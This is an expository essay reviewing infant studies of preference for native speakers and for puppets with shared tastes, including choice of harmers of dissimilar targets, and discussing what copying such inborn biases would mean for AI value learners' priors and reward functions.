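# Infants' preference for those like themselves, and what it implies for copying inborn human values into AI

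## What the infant studies measure and what a built-in prior would be

Developmental psychologists report that babies favour some individuals over others well before they can talk. In their first year, babies prefer people who speak the language they hear at home, and they prefer a puppet that helps another puppet to one that gets in its way. Some experiments suggest that they also prefer a puppet that shares their taste in food. A similarity preference means liking an individual more because it shares one's taste, language or some other trait. Adults with such preferences often also divide people into an in-group, whom they treat as members of their own group, and an out-group, whom they do not.

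A designer who wants an AI to start with human-like values, instead of learning all of them from nothing, may look to infants to see what people start with. Infants' early preferences seem mixed. The US National Science Foundation reported in its article *Baby biases* that three-month-olds favoured a character that helped another up a hill, but that babies of 9 and 14 months reached for a puppet that stole a ball, provided the victim did not share the babies' taste in food. The second result looks like parochial bias, which means caring more about the welfare of similar or familiar people than about everyone else's, or welcoming harm to everyone else.

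Laura Namy, a programme director at the foundation, said in the same article that infants do act differently depending on what they have seen, "but we don't really know why." Infants cannot explain themselves or follow instructions, so researchers have to rely on where babies look and what they reach for. Almost every dispute about infant bias is about how much researchers can infer from those two behaviours.

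### Looking, reaching and expecting

Preferential looking is the simplest of the methods. A researcher shows an infant two things at once and compares how long the infant looks at each. *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) cites an experiment in which babies a few hours old saw their mother's face and a stranger's. Those who had already spent some hours with their mother looked longer at her, while those who had hardly seen her showed no systematic preference. When infants consistently look longer at one thing, the result shows that they can tell the two apart and that one holds their gaze longer. If they look equally at both, the researcher learns little, because they may have noticed the difference but had no preference.

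Liking is only one reason to look longer at a face. Another may be that practice has made that kind of face easier to take in. Earlier studies had found that infants look longer at faces of their own race, so Kinzler and Spelke (2011), in *Do infants show social preferences for people differing in race?*, tested whether infants also prefer to take toys from people of their own race. They showed 24 white ten-month-olds a film of a Black woman and a white woman each holding out the same toy, and then real toys appeared on the table as if from the screen. Eleven infants took more toys from the Black woman, six took more from the white woman, and seven took equally from both. An experiment with 24 infants could miss a weak preference, but the small difference here was in the opposite direction from an own-race bias. Infants can evidently look longer at one kind of face without being more willing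 to interact with people who have it.

Looking times are also hard to interpret because infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar and sometimes at what is new. One common explanation is that they look at a familiar thing until they have finished taking it in, and only then turn to the new one. The evidence for this explanation is patchy, and *ManyBabies 5*, a large study designed to test it, describes the causes of infants' visual preferences as "poorly understood". With some effort, a researcher could therefore interpret a longer look at either the familiar speaker or the stranger as a preference for one's own kind.

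In a choice test, the infant's first reach towards one of two characters or objects counts as the preference. The puppet version dates from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), in which Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a character with googly eyes trying and failing to climb a hill. Then either a helper pushed it up from below or a hinderer pushed it down from above. Infants of both ages tended to reach for the helper when offered the two. The climber is the target, the character that the others help or harm. Later shows sometimes replace the hinderer with a harmer, which takes something from the target.

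Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, describes the procedure. The infant sits on a parent's lap and watches helping and hindering in turn until it habituates, or loses interest. Hamlin counts an infant as habituated when its looking time over three successive events falls below half of what it was over the first three. The parent then turns the chair away from the screen and closes both eyes to avoid influencing the child. An experimenter who does not know which character did what holds up a board with the two figures about 30 centimetres apart, lowers it into reach and says, "Who do you like?" The infant's choice is the first figure it touches while looking at it.

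Each infant makes one choice, so the evidence is the number of infants who chose each figure. When Hamlin ran the original films again, 20 of 24 infants chose the helper. If infants chose at random, a split that uneven would occur in about two of every thousand experiments. But the experiment, which also tested a rival set of films, used 48 infants and excluded another 30, mostly because they fussed, they chose neither figure or someone made a procedural mistake.

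If many more infants choose the helper than the hinderer, infants as a group are more willing to approach the helper, but this doesn't show whether they like the helper, dislike the hinderer, or both. Researchers can separate these by adding a neutral character that neither helps nor hinders. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom found that infants preferred the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer.

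Infants may also reach for the helper for reasons unrelated to helping. Critics pointed out that the climber in the 2007 show bounced up and down at the top of the hill. In their own version, ten-month-olds chose whichever character appeared together with the bouncing, even if it was the hinderer. Hamlin responded with new films that tested the two explanations separately. When the climber's eyes pointed fixedly uphill but it never bounced, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. When it bounced but its eyes rolled loose, so that it did not seem to be aiming for the top, only 12 of 25 did. Bouncing therefore cannot fully explain the preference, at least for her films. The result also shows that infants' choices can depend heavily on a small detail such as the climber's eyes. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a repeat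 of the helper-hinderer test in 37 laboratories did not find the preference.

Researchers also use looking time to test what infants expect, a method called violation of expectation. They first let infants get used to a scene, then show them two endings, one that fits the expectation being tested and one that breaks it. They take longer looking at the odd ending as a sign of surprise. In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) describe the 1985 experiment by Baillargeon and others that started this line of work. Infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box in its way. In one ending the screen stopped at the box, and in the other it went on through the full half circle, as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the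 full swing, even though they had just grown bored of that movement. When the box was out of the screen's path, the difference disappeared. Margoni and colleagues argue that a control like this allows researchers to conclude that infants expected the box to still be there and to stop the screen.

The standing objection is that infants look longer at anything that is visually new, whether or not it surprises them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, measured both effects inside the same experiments, pooling 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. They defined them as two differences in looking time:

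- effect of unexpectedness = looking at the unexpected ending − looking at the expected ending
- effect of visual novelty = looking at the expected ending − looking at the last familiar scene

Unexpectedness added about 2.1 seconds (0.29 standard deviations) and visual novelty about 1.7 (0.24), too small a gap to count as a real difference. Older infants responded less to unexpected endings, but age made no difference to the effect of novelty. This is good evidence that surprise is more than a by-product of novelty. However, weak results may have gone unpublished, as there was some sign of this in one of two checks. If so, the figure for unexpectedness is somewhat too high.

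However, the pooled studies concern objects and individual agents, and none of this settles what happened in any single experiment. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when an object was new and when someone had secretly switched it, so looking time alone could not distinguish the two cases. Paulus would abandon the method altogether. His objection is strongest for busy scenes in which several characters pursue goals, such as shows about groups and loyalties, because the researcher has to assume that the infant follows the whole plot and attends to the part that matters.

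Even a sound result of this kind is evidence of what infants expect to happen, which is different from what they want to happen. In the original hill study, as the science journalist Goldman recounted in *Scientific American*, ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber later went up to the hinderer instead of the helper, as though this surprised them. Six-month-olds did not, yet they reached for the helper just as the older infants did. An infant can apparently prefer the helper without detectably expecting the climber to do the same. Margoni and colleagues, who defend the method, add that finding an expectation at some age typically reveals little about how the infant acquired it.

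### Three meanings of "prior"

A value learner is an AI system that works out what people value from their behaviour, their words or their feedback. Suppose that such a system watches someone pass over the cake and take an apple. The person may like apples, may be on a diet, or may be leaving the cake for a friend. The observation fits all of these, so the system's conclusion depends partly on what it thought likely beforehand. What a learner assumes before it sees any evidence is its prior. In the notation of probability,

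P(v | e) ∝ P(e | v) × P(v)

where v is a guess about what the person values and e is the evidence. P(v) is the prior, P(e | v) is how likely the evidence would be if the guess were right, and the left-hand side is how plausible the guess is once the evidence is in.

In discussions of human-like machines, "built-in prior" can mean this or either of two other things a designer might install, and what would be copied from infants depends on which is meant.

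A built-in prior can mean P(v) itself, an assumption about what people value, such as "people probably care more about their friends than about strangers." This assumption describes people, so a system can hold it without caring more about anyone's friends, and enough evidence can change it.

It can also mean a term in the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for a learning system and so determines what it is trained to seek. The human counterpart is a social drive, an inborn source of reward or displeasure that depends on other people, such as sympathy. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2025), who writes on AI safety and the brain, gives an example he calls massively oversimplified: if I am unhappy and notice that someone else is happy, issue a negative reward. This term would produce envy, and learning more about other people would not remove it, because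 it is not a belief that could turn out to be false. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts run "from kind to cruel" and that much the same machinery underlies both ends.

Finally, it can mean a rule about whom to learn from, such as "give more weight to what speakers of your own language show you." Infants may follow something like it. In *‘Native’ Objects and Collaborators* (Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke, 2012), ten-month-olds picked a toy shown to them by a native speaker over one shown by a foreign speaker. Goslings are a starker case. In Byrnes's account, a gosling fixes on a suitable object 13 to 16 hours after hatching and follows it from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot. A rule like this doesn't specify what is good, but it affects which evidence reaches the learner and so can shape everything the learner later concludes.

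Different infant methods bear on different kinds of built-in prior. A choice test measures liking, so its nearest equivalent in a machine is a term in the reward function. Tests of expectation are closer to assumptions about how people behave, and the toy experiment with native speakers is closer to a rule about teachers. If a designer read that infants reach for a character who harms a puppet with different tastes, and then programmed a value learner to assume that people want outsiders harmed, the designer would be building in something the experiment did not measure.

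### The warning as an argument

Read as a warning to AI designers, the infant findings are the opening of an argument with four steps.

1. Infants evaluate others parochially: they favour those who are like them and accept, or even welcome, harm to those who are not.
2. This way of evaluating is inborn. Infants do not pick it up from the people around them.
3. Proposals to give machines human-like social drives or starting assumptions would copy inborn human evaluation.
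4. Copying it would carry the bias over, so that the machine too would care less about some people than about others, or welcome harm to them.

The parochial claim rests mainly on *Not Like Me = Bad* (Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2013), which used the puppets with different tastes in food. Hamlin recalls that the 2007 hill study raised the possibility that the capacity to evaluate others is "universal and unlearned", but that remark was about judging helpers and hinderers. Whether favouring one's own kind is also unlearned is a separate question, although Spelke and Kinzler (2007) suggested in *Core knowledge* that human thinking may rest in part on an early system for representing social partners, alongside those for objects, actions, number and space.

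Some AI researchers propose copying inborn human traits into AI. Byrnes, for example, sees reverse-engineering the innate reactions behind human social behaviour as one path to safe AI. Children offer the only precedent for what happens to a bias after it is built in. *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren't Like Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reported Hamlin's view that even if such biases are basic, they do not have to lead to xenophobia and conflict between groups, and that upbringing should address them directly.

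## Looking and reaching tests with native and foreign speakers

Newborns prefer the sound of their native language to that of a foreign one, but that is different from preferring the people who speak it. *The native language of social cognition* (Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke, 2007) separated the two preferences by testing infants after the speakers had stopped talking.

### Silent faces and identical toys

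Infants aged five to six months watched films of two women who spoke to them one after the other. Both women then appeared side by side, smiling and silent, and the researchers measured how much of the time the infant looked at each. The infants had watched the women about equally while the women talked, so neither face was more familiar at the test.

In the first experiment, the researchers played one woman's English normally and the other woman's backwards. To test whether familiar speech makes anything paired with it more attractive, they played the same recordings to another group of infants while coloured shapes moved on the screen. The third experiment compared English with Spanish. Both women spoke both languages, so each could speak English to some infants and Spanish to others. This meant that a more appealing face could not explain the result.

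To test accent, the researchers showed films of the same two women to infants in Boston and Paris. One woman was a native English speaker and the other a native French speaker. Both spoke English in the Boston films and French in the Paris films, so the woman who sounded native in one city sounded foreign in the other.

| What the infants had heard | Infants | Share of looking at the forward or native side | Infants who favoured that side |
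|---|---|---|---|
| English forwards or backwards, with faces | 22 | 61.03% | 17 |
| English forwards or backwards, with moving shapes | 24 | 50.95% | 12 |
| English or Spanish, with faces | 24 | 61.25% | 19 |
| Native or foreign accent, with faces | 24 | 56.5% | 18 |

Familiar speech made infants look longer at a person but not at a shape. The accent result is the weakest of the three positive ones. To judge whether an average differs from the 50% expected by chance, researchers compute

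t = (average share − 50%) / standard error of the average

and work out how often chance alone would produce a t that large. For accent, t was 1.94. Kinzler and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction, and on that test the figure is about 3 in 100. A two-tailed test counts both directions and gives about 6.5 in 100, which is above the usual cut-off of 5. The comparison of English with Spanish, where t was 2.65, passes either way.

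A one-tailed test makes sense when a result in the opposite direction would mean nothing, but infants sometimes look longer at what is new to them. Still, 18 of the 24 infants favoured the native accent, and a split that uneven would occur by chance in only about 2 in 100 experiments. So there is some evidence that accent alone affects where infants look, but it is weaker than the evidence for language. The reaching tests with infants described below all compared languages, not accents.

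The researchers also gave a choice test to 16 ten-month-olds in Boston and 16 in Paris. The infants watched one woman speak English and another speak French. Then, silently and in unison, the women held up identical soft toys and lowered them out of view just as two real toys appeared on the table. Over four rounds, infants in Boston reached more often for the English speaker's toy, and infants in Paris reached more often for the French speaker's.

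This is the best-controlled infant result on language. Infants in both cities saw the same films, so the women's looks or manner can't explain why the two groups chose differently. The toys were identical, and nobody was speaking when the infants reached. Infants tested this way also don't automatically choose whoever looks more familiar, since Kinzler and Spelke used the same method and found no own-race preference.

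### Food, presents and friends

Choosing a food is riskier for a baby than choosing a toy, because eating the wrong thing can be dangerous. In *Social Information Guides Infants' Selection of Foods*, Shutts, Kinzler and colleagues (2009) tested whether language also affects what 12-month-olds choose to eat. Infants this age will put almost anything in their mouths, and most tasted both foods in the experiment when offered them one at a time.

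In the first version, an English speaker smiled and said "yummy" over one fruit sauce while a French speaker scowled over another. Eighteen infants from English-speaking homes were then offered both. Going by the reported averages, 14 reached for the English speaker's food and three for the French speaker's. Their choices could have reflected the speakers' moods rather than their languages, so in the second version both women smiled and praised their food. By the same calculation, 17 infants chose the English speaker's food, seven chose the French speaker's and four chose neither. The second result was narrowly statistically significant.

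Infants might have recognised "yummy" and chosen the food that came with a word they knew. Shutts and colleagues raise this possibility, though most of the infants had tasted both sauces and knew that both were good. They also note that they had no neutral or silent eater for comparison. The toy experiments had no such comparison either, so these results show a similarity preference but don't show whether infants dislike foreign speakers.

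In the 2007 toy experiment, infants might have preferred to take something from a native speaker without caring about the toy itself. Kinzler and colleagues addressed this in their 2012 study by having the speakers offer nothing. A native speaker and a foreign speaker appeared on screen, one holding a toy frog and the other a toy cow. Neither looked at or mentioned the real toys on the table. An experimenter then rolled the infant's high chair up to the table. Over four rounds, the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the native speaker's kind of toy 1.69 times on average and for the foreign speaker's 0.94 times. Eleven infants favoured the native speaker's toy, one favoured the foreign speaker's and four chose equally. This suggests that a speaker's language can affect how infants treat an object even when she doesn't offer it to them.

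The same study tested whether older children also give more to native speakers. In a game, 16 children near Boston and 16 in Paris, all about two and a half years old, dropped a "present" into one of two boxes. The present appeared on screen in front of the woman whose box they had chosen, and she smiled. Each child had two presents to give, and on average they gave 1.3 to the native speaker and 0.66 to the foreign speaker.

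Some of them had already taken a toy from one of the women and might have been returning a favour. Among the 16 who gave before they took anything, 12 gave their first present to the native speaker and four to the foreign speaker. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this check is weaker than the main result. When the same children took toys, their preference for the native speaker was not statistically reliable, and some doubted the trick that made the toys appear.

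By the age of five, children can simply say whom they would like as a friend. Kinzler, Shutts and colleagues (2009), in *Accent Trumps Race in Guiding Children's Social Preferences*, showed English-speaking children near Boston pairs of children's faces and played a voice for each. Children chose the English speaker over the French speaker 78% of the time, and the American accent over the French accent 80% of the time. The researchers ran several further comparisons to find out what the preference depended on:

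- Asked whom they could understand, children picked French-accented English over French 85% of the time. Asked whom they wanted as a friend, they picked it 60% of the time, too close to half for the researchers to call it a preference.
- When the faces were silent, white children chose the white face over the Black face 77% of the time. When the white face came with a French accent and the Black face with an American one, they chose the Black child 71% of the time.
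- Children also chose unnaturally stretched faces with American accents over normal faces with French accents, 81% of the time.

The first comparison suggests that children were not just choosing people they could talk to, although the 60% result leans towards that explanation and only 16 children took part. The stretched faces were a check on whether familiarity explained the choices. These children might have met more people of other races than people with foreign accents, and so found the accent stranger than the face. But no child regularly meets people with stretched faces, and the children still chose by accent rather than by face.

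Kinzler and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have favoured paying attention to accent more than to race, because neighbouring groups in prehistory probably sounded different but looked much the same. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. Five-year-olds have had years to learn which accents the people around them have and how adults treat those who sound foreign, so their choices provide little evidence about what was present at birth.

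### Why infants favour native speakers

At least three explanations fit the basic finding. Infants may want to affiliate with members of their own group. They may find it easier to look at or deal with someone who seems familiar. Or they may seek out people likely to teach them something useful.

In 2007, Kinzler and colleagues leaned towards affiliation as the explanation for the preference. They suggested that it could be a "foundation for later-developing preferences and conflicts among social groups", though they added that the path between them "may be long and circuitous". They also noted that because children have to learn their language, experience must shape whom they favour. If anything here is inborn, it is a tendency to favour speakers of whatever language one grows up with.

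*Infants' preferences for native speakers are associated with an expectation of information* (Begus, Gliga and Southgate, 2016) proposed the third explanation. A person who speaks the baby's language probably shares the baby's culture, and so is a better guide to things that vary between cultures, such as what to eat and how to use a tool. Infants who want to learn have good reason to watch that person, whether or not they feel any loyalty to her.

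To test this, Begus and colleagues used theta waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity measured with scalp electrodes, as a sign that an infant expects to learn something. In adults, this rhythm strengthens just before they see something they are trying to memorise, and stronger activity predicts better recall. The researchers first checked whether something similar happens in 11-month-olds. Infants watched one woman who named objects or showed what they were for, and another who only said "Oooh" or handled the objects. Later, when each woman appeared behind a new object but had not yet done anything, theta activity over the front of the head was stronger for the informative woman. They found no reliable difference over the central or rear areas, which they had included for comparison.

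They then replaced the informative and uninformative women with a native and a foreign speaker. Theta activity rose more while infants waited for the native speaker. This is fairly direct evidence that infants expect to learn more from her, but it does not show that this is why they prefer her. Infants might also pay closer attention to what someone is about to do if they already like her, which could produce the same brain activity.

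Other experiments have the same difficulty. Soley and Sebastián Gallés, in *Infants prefer tunes previously introduced by speakers of their native language*, played two new tunes to 32 seven-month-olds from mainly Spanish-speaking families. A Spanish speaker introduced one tune and a German speaker the other, and infants heard each three times. They later listened to the Spanish speaker's tune for about 17.5 seconds at a time and to the German speaker's for 14.5, and 22 of the 32 listened longer to the Spanish speaker's. Infants had heard both tunes equally often, so exposure to the tunes cannot explain the difference. But they may have treated the Spanish speaker as a good guide to music, or their liking for a familiar-sounding person may have extended to whatever she presented.

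In *Infants' Selectively Pay Attention to the Information They Receive*, 40 infants watched a native and a foreign speaker each present an object. The infants looked equally long at both speakers and both objects during the lesson, but later looked longer at the object the native speaker had shown. That fits the idea that infants give more weight to what native speakers teach them. However, they also looked longer at a new object than at either of the ones they had seen, so a long look did not always mean that they had retained the earlier lesson.

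Colomer, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Infants' Preferential Looking Toward Native Language Speakers*, found that infants' preference for looking at native speakers changes with age. At about five months, infants looked longer at the native speaker, as in the 2007 study. At about nine months, they showed no preference between still faces, but they looked more at the native speaker when the women grasped and lifted a toy. Colomer and colleagues therefore favour a combination of two explanations. Younger infants may look at whatever is familiar, while older ones look at native speakers when they expect their actions to be informative. They offer this as a possibility, and the timing of the looks supports it better than it supports a general liking for native speakers.

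A later repeat also found a change with age, but a slightly different one. In *Who spoke that language?* (2024), Marcet, Birulés and colleagues tested 156 infants in Catalonia with speakers of Catalan and Spanish. Four-month-olds spent 55% of their looking time on the face of the woman who spoke the language they heard most, and 39% on the other woman's. Six-month-olds had no reliable preference, although infants of about that age did in the 2007 study. Ten-month-olds looked more at the woman who spoke the less familiar language, by 53% to 40%, but only during the first half of the eight-second test. Catalan and Spanish sound alike, and most infants in the region hear at least some of both, which may have weakened any preference.

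Despite the reversal in looking at ten months, infants of that age in Boston and Paris took toys from the native speaker. The two results are consistent if longer looks reflect curiosity and reaches reflect whom or what infants want to approach. The 2007 looking results are therefore weak evidence of group loyalty, and most of the support for that claim has to come from the toy and food choices.

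It is also unclear whether infants think of the women as speakers of a particular language. When Marcet and colleagues played Catalan or Spanish over the two silent faces, infants did not consistently look at the woman who had spoken it. *Infants Do Not Reliably Track When Bilingual Speakers Switch Languages* (2025) reports four experiments with 80 infants aged roughly 7 to 10 months. A man and a woman each spoke only English or only Arabic until the infants lost interest, and then they swapped languages. The infants did not look reliably longer after the swap, even when the researchers pooled all four experiments. Three of the four used voices without faces, so the test was harder in some ways than the 2007 one. Still, an infant could prefer the English speaker because her face now seems familiar or pleasant, without remembering what language she spoke or sorting people into an in-group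 and an out-group.

Familiarity therefore seems to best explain the looking preference at around five months. Towards the end of the first year, there is good evidence that infants show the preference because they are seeking information. If so, the preference works as a rule about whom to learn from, and a machine that copied it could learn one community's values better than another's.

Affiliation remains a possible explanation, especially for older children. *Selective facial mimicry of native over foreign speakers in preverbal infants* reports that infants who watched an English and an Italian speaker open their mouths and raise their eyebrows copied the native speaker more. Adults often copy people they feel close to, but copying is also a way to learn. The presents are harder to explain as a search for information, since a child learns little by giving a ball away. But those children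 were already two and a half, and they may have hoped for something in return.

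## Choice tests with puppets: shared tastes, and harm to those who differ

Someone who speaks a baby's native language is both similar to the baby and familiar, because the baby hears that language every day. Experiments with speakers therefore cannot easily separate similarity from familiarity. Puppets make this easier because two new puppets are equally unfamiliar, and a researcher can make either one similar by giving it the baby's taste in food. A puppet that likes green beans matches one baby and differs from another. If babies still favour the matching puppet, familiarity cannot be the reason.

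### Crackers, green beans and mittens

Mahajan and Wynn (2012), in *Origins of “Us” versus “Them”*, ran this test with babies who could not yet talk. Each baby chose between graham crackers and green beans, then watched two puppets taste both foods. One puppet liked the crackers and disliked the beans, and the other had the opposite taste. The baby then chose between the puppets. Of the 32 infants, 27 (84%) chose the puppet that shared their taste, a split that would occur by chance in about one of every 10,000 experiments. These counts come from *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants’ Preference for Similar Others* (2019), a later replication attempt that did not find the preference.

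*Değer Çatışmasının Kökenleri* (Wynn, 2021), the Turkish translation of an essay Wynn published in 2016, reports that infants also preferred the puppet that shared their taste when the options were crackers and Cheerios, a cereal that babies tend to like just as much. Wynn found the same preference with yellow and orange mittens. These results count against the possibility that Mahajan and Wynn's infants, about three quarters of whom preferred crackers, just liked whichever puppet praised crackers.

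The preference disappeared when infants chose their food last. In that version, 16 infants watched the puppets, chose one and then chose a food. Only seven (44%) had picked the puppet that shared their taste. The gap between 84% and 44% is too large to dismiss as luck, since groups of these sizes would differ that much by chance in only about 6 of every thousand experiments. But it has at least two possible explanations.

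One explanation is salience, meaning how much the match stands out to the infant. An infant who has just reached for a cracker has that choice fresh in mind and may notice when a puppet praises the same food. An infant who hasn't chosen yet has less to compare the puppets with. If this explanation is right, infants do prefer puppets who share their tastes, but they need a reminder of their own taste before they show it.

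The other explanation is that parents influenced the infants' choices. When the food choice came first, parents saw it before watching the puppets, so they could work out which puppet matched. A parent who guessed the purpose of the experiment might have leaned towards that puppet without meaning to. When the food choice came last, parents couldn't know which puppet would match. Changing the order therefore changed both what the parents knew and what the infants had in mind, and the results alone can't separate the two effects. The 2019 repeat gave parents information that might have influenced them and found no sign that it affected the infants' choices.

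Another of Wynn's results fits the salience explanation better. When the experimenter handed infants and puppets an item, such as orange mittens, instead of letting them choose, infants no longer favoured the puppet with the same item. Parents could presumably see which puppet matched here too, so if they were steering the choices, infants should still have preferred it.

Wynn concludes that infants care about shared opinions, not about looking alike or being in the same situation. That may be right, but infants may also remember something they chose more easily than something they were handed. In both versions that found no preference, the infants had not made a choice of their own before seeing the puppets. The evidence therefore supports a preference for a puppet that agrees with what the infant has just done, but it is weaker evidence that infants prefer those who share their lasting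 tastes.

It is also unclear how long those tastes last. In another experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, described in the 2019 paper, 48 infants aged about 16 months chose four times between red and purple Cheerios. Fourteen chose the same colour every time and 14 chose each colour twice. If all had chosen at random, about six would have chosen the same colour every time, so some infants did have a preference, but many apparently did not. Crackers and beans differ much more than two colours of cereal, so infants' choices between them are probably better evidence of taste. Still, these experiments decide which puppet counts as similar from a single reach, which is a rough measure of taste.

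Adults are less selective than infants about which similarities matter to them. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour their own group even when an experimenter assigns the groups arbitrarily. Wynn, Bloom and colleagues (2018), in *Not Noble Savages after all*, note that children do the same when researchers randomly give them red or blue T-shirts. According to Wynn, three-year-olds fall in between. They prefer people who share their opinions or hair colour, but less often prefer those wearing the same colour of shirt. Mahajan and Wynn suggest that an inborn preference for similarity may come first and that cultural values strengthen it later. If so, the readiness to take sides over anything, which makes group bias so worrying in adults, is at least partly acquired in childhood.

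Wynn offers several reasons why preferring like-minded people might have helped our ancestors. Someone who shares your taste for sea bass may know where to catch them. A shared taste may also signal a shared culture, and people who agree can act together to get what they want. The first reason resembles the information-seeking explanation for infants' preference for native speakers. An infant who favours the matching puppet may be choosing someone to learn from, but affection would produce the same choice in the experiment.

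### Harm to a puppet with different tastes

Preferring the puppet that shares one's taste is fairly harmless. Hamlin, Mahajan, Liberman and Wynn wanted to know whether it also changes how infants judge those who treat the puppets well or badly. Their 2013 study had four phases:

1. The infant chose between graham crackers and green beans.
2. Two rabbit puppets tasted both foods. One liked the food that the infant had chosen and disliked the other, and the second rabbit had the opposite taste.
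3. One of the rabbits became the target. It bounced and caught a ball, then dropped it, and the ball went towards one of two dog puppets at the back of the stage. In some shows the helper dog gave the ball back. In the others the harmer dog took the ball and ran away with it. The shows alternated until the infant habituated.
4. An experimenter gave the infant a choice test with the two dogs.

Half of the infants saw the rabbit with their own taste lose its ball, and half saw the other rabbit lose it. The puppeteer in the third phase did not know whether the rabbit matched the infant. The experimenter who offered the dogs did not know which dog had helped or which rabbit had been the target. The design is strong because both groups saw the dogs do the same things. If infants were simply drawn to the dog that ran away, for example, they should have chosen it regardless of which rabbit had lost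 the ball.

Among nine-month-olds, 12 of 16 chose the helper when the target shared their taste, and 13 of 16 chose the harmer when it did not. Among 14-month-olds, all eight infants chose the helper in the first case and all eight chose the harmer in the second. Eight infants may sound like very few, but a unanimous result is unlikely even in a group that small. If each infant is equally likely to choose either dog, the probability of a split at least as uneven as k out of n, in either direction, is

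p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where k is the larger number and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k infants out of n. For 8 out of 8 this gives 2/256, or about 0.8%. For 13 out of 16 it gives about 2%, and for 12 out of 16 about 8%. The nine-month-olds' preference for the harmer was therefore statistically significant, while their preference for the helper narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 5%.

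Infants' choice of the harmer needs explaining, because they usually favour the helper in the same kind of show. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* recounts that five-month-olds who knew nothing about the target's tastes reached for the puppet that returned the ball rather than the one that took it. Wynn and colleagues cite a study in which infants even took a small offering from a nice character over a larger one from a mean character, unless the difference was extreme. The target's taste in food was apparently enough to reverse the preference for the kinder dog.

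To separate liking from disliking, the researchers added a neutral puppet in a second experiment. It jumped up and down alone on stage before the ball shows began. At the end, each infant chose between the neutral puppet and either the helper or the harmer. There were 64 infants of each age, in groups of 16.

At 14 months, when the target rabbit's taste was the opposite of the infant's, 15 of 16 infants preferred the harmer to the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the helper. So infants of this age seem both to favour the character that steals from the rabbit and to avoid the one that is kind to it. Familiarity cannot explain both results, because infants had seen both the helper and the harmer many times by the end, yet they preferred only the harmer to the neutral puppet.

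When the target shared their taste, 12 of 16 infants preferred the helper to the neutral puppet, and 11 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the harmer. Neither result is significant alone, but the combined result is. The table below combines the two comparisons involving the neutral puppet, counting it as the more helpful puppet when paired with the harmer and the more harmful one when paired with the helper.

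| Age and choice | Target shared the infant's taste: chose the more helpful character | Target had the opposite taste: chose the more harmful character |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, helper or harmer | 12 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 14 months, helper or harmer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 9 months, neutral puppet or one of the others | 21 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| 14 months, neutral puppet or one of the others | 23 of 32 | 28 of 32 |

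The nine-month-olds did not show the pattern in the second experiment. When the target had the opposite taste, exactly half chose the more harmful character, as expected by chance. The claim that infants in their first year prefer those who harm dissimilar others therefore rests on 13 of 16 infants in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that younger infants may find comparisons with a neutral puppet harder, or that their preference may be weaker. The National Science Foundation article reported the result for both ages without mentioning the nine-month-olds' chance performance, so a reader could easily conclude that the evidence was equally strong at 9 and 14 months.

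The sample sizes in the 2013 paper are also inconsistent. The text gives 36 nine-month-olds in the first experiment, but the graph shows two groups of 16, and the reported percentages and probabilities fit groups of that size. The main text does not explain the other four. The summary mentions more than 200 infants, but the analyses of the two experiments included only 176, or 180 if 36 is correct. The total exceeds 200 only if it includes infants the researchers tested and then excluded.

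Those exclusions were most common among the 14-month-olds, the group with the most striking results. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 28 of the 92 they tested. Ten were fussy, ten would not choose a puppet, seven were excluded because of procedural mistakes, and one because a parent interfered. The researchers speculate that the neutral comparison was difficult and that the session was too long for infants of this age. The missing infants probably don't account for the main finding. Even if all ten who would not choose had seen the target with the opposite taste and would have picked the less harmful character, 28 of 42 infants would still have picked the other character.

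Parents were present for the food choice in this study too, so they may have known which rabbit matched their infant. But parents who unwittingly steered their infants would more likely have steered them towards the kind dog than towards the thief. Parental influence is therefore a less likely explanation for this result than for the 2012 one.

In their later article, Wynn and colleagues describe the results more strongly than the data allow. They cite the 2013 study as evidence that babies care more about seeing those who differ from them treated badly than about seeing the like-minded treated well. The numbers at 14 months lean that way, with 28 of 32 against 23 of 32, but the 2013 paper reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Among nine-month-olds in the same experiment, the numbers lean the opposite way.

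Wynn and colleagues also write that infants appear "actively to dislike" those with different views. This is a plausible inference from the choice of the harmer, but neither study tested it directly by offering infants a choice between the rabbit with the opposite taste and a rabbit whose tastes they did not know. That comparison matters because infants can like one group without disliking another. *Foundations of infants' social group evaluations* (Pun, Ferera and colleagues, 2017) found that infants who viewed native speakers positively showed no reliable dislike of foreign ones.

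### Why infants might choose the harmer

Hamlin told the radio programme Science Friday, in *For Babies, It's Better To Like What I Like* (2013), that the result surprised her. She had expected infants to be torn between their usual liking for kindness and their coolness towards the rabbit whose tastes differed from theirs, and perhaps to be confused. Instead, infants in the first experiment chose the puppet that harmed that rabbit about as consistently as they chose the puppet that helped the rabbit who shared their tastes. She and her colleagues leave open several explanations, and more than one may be true.

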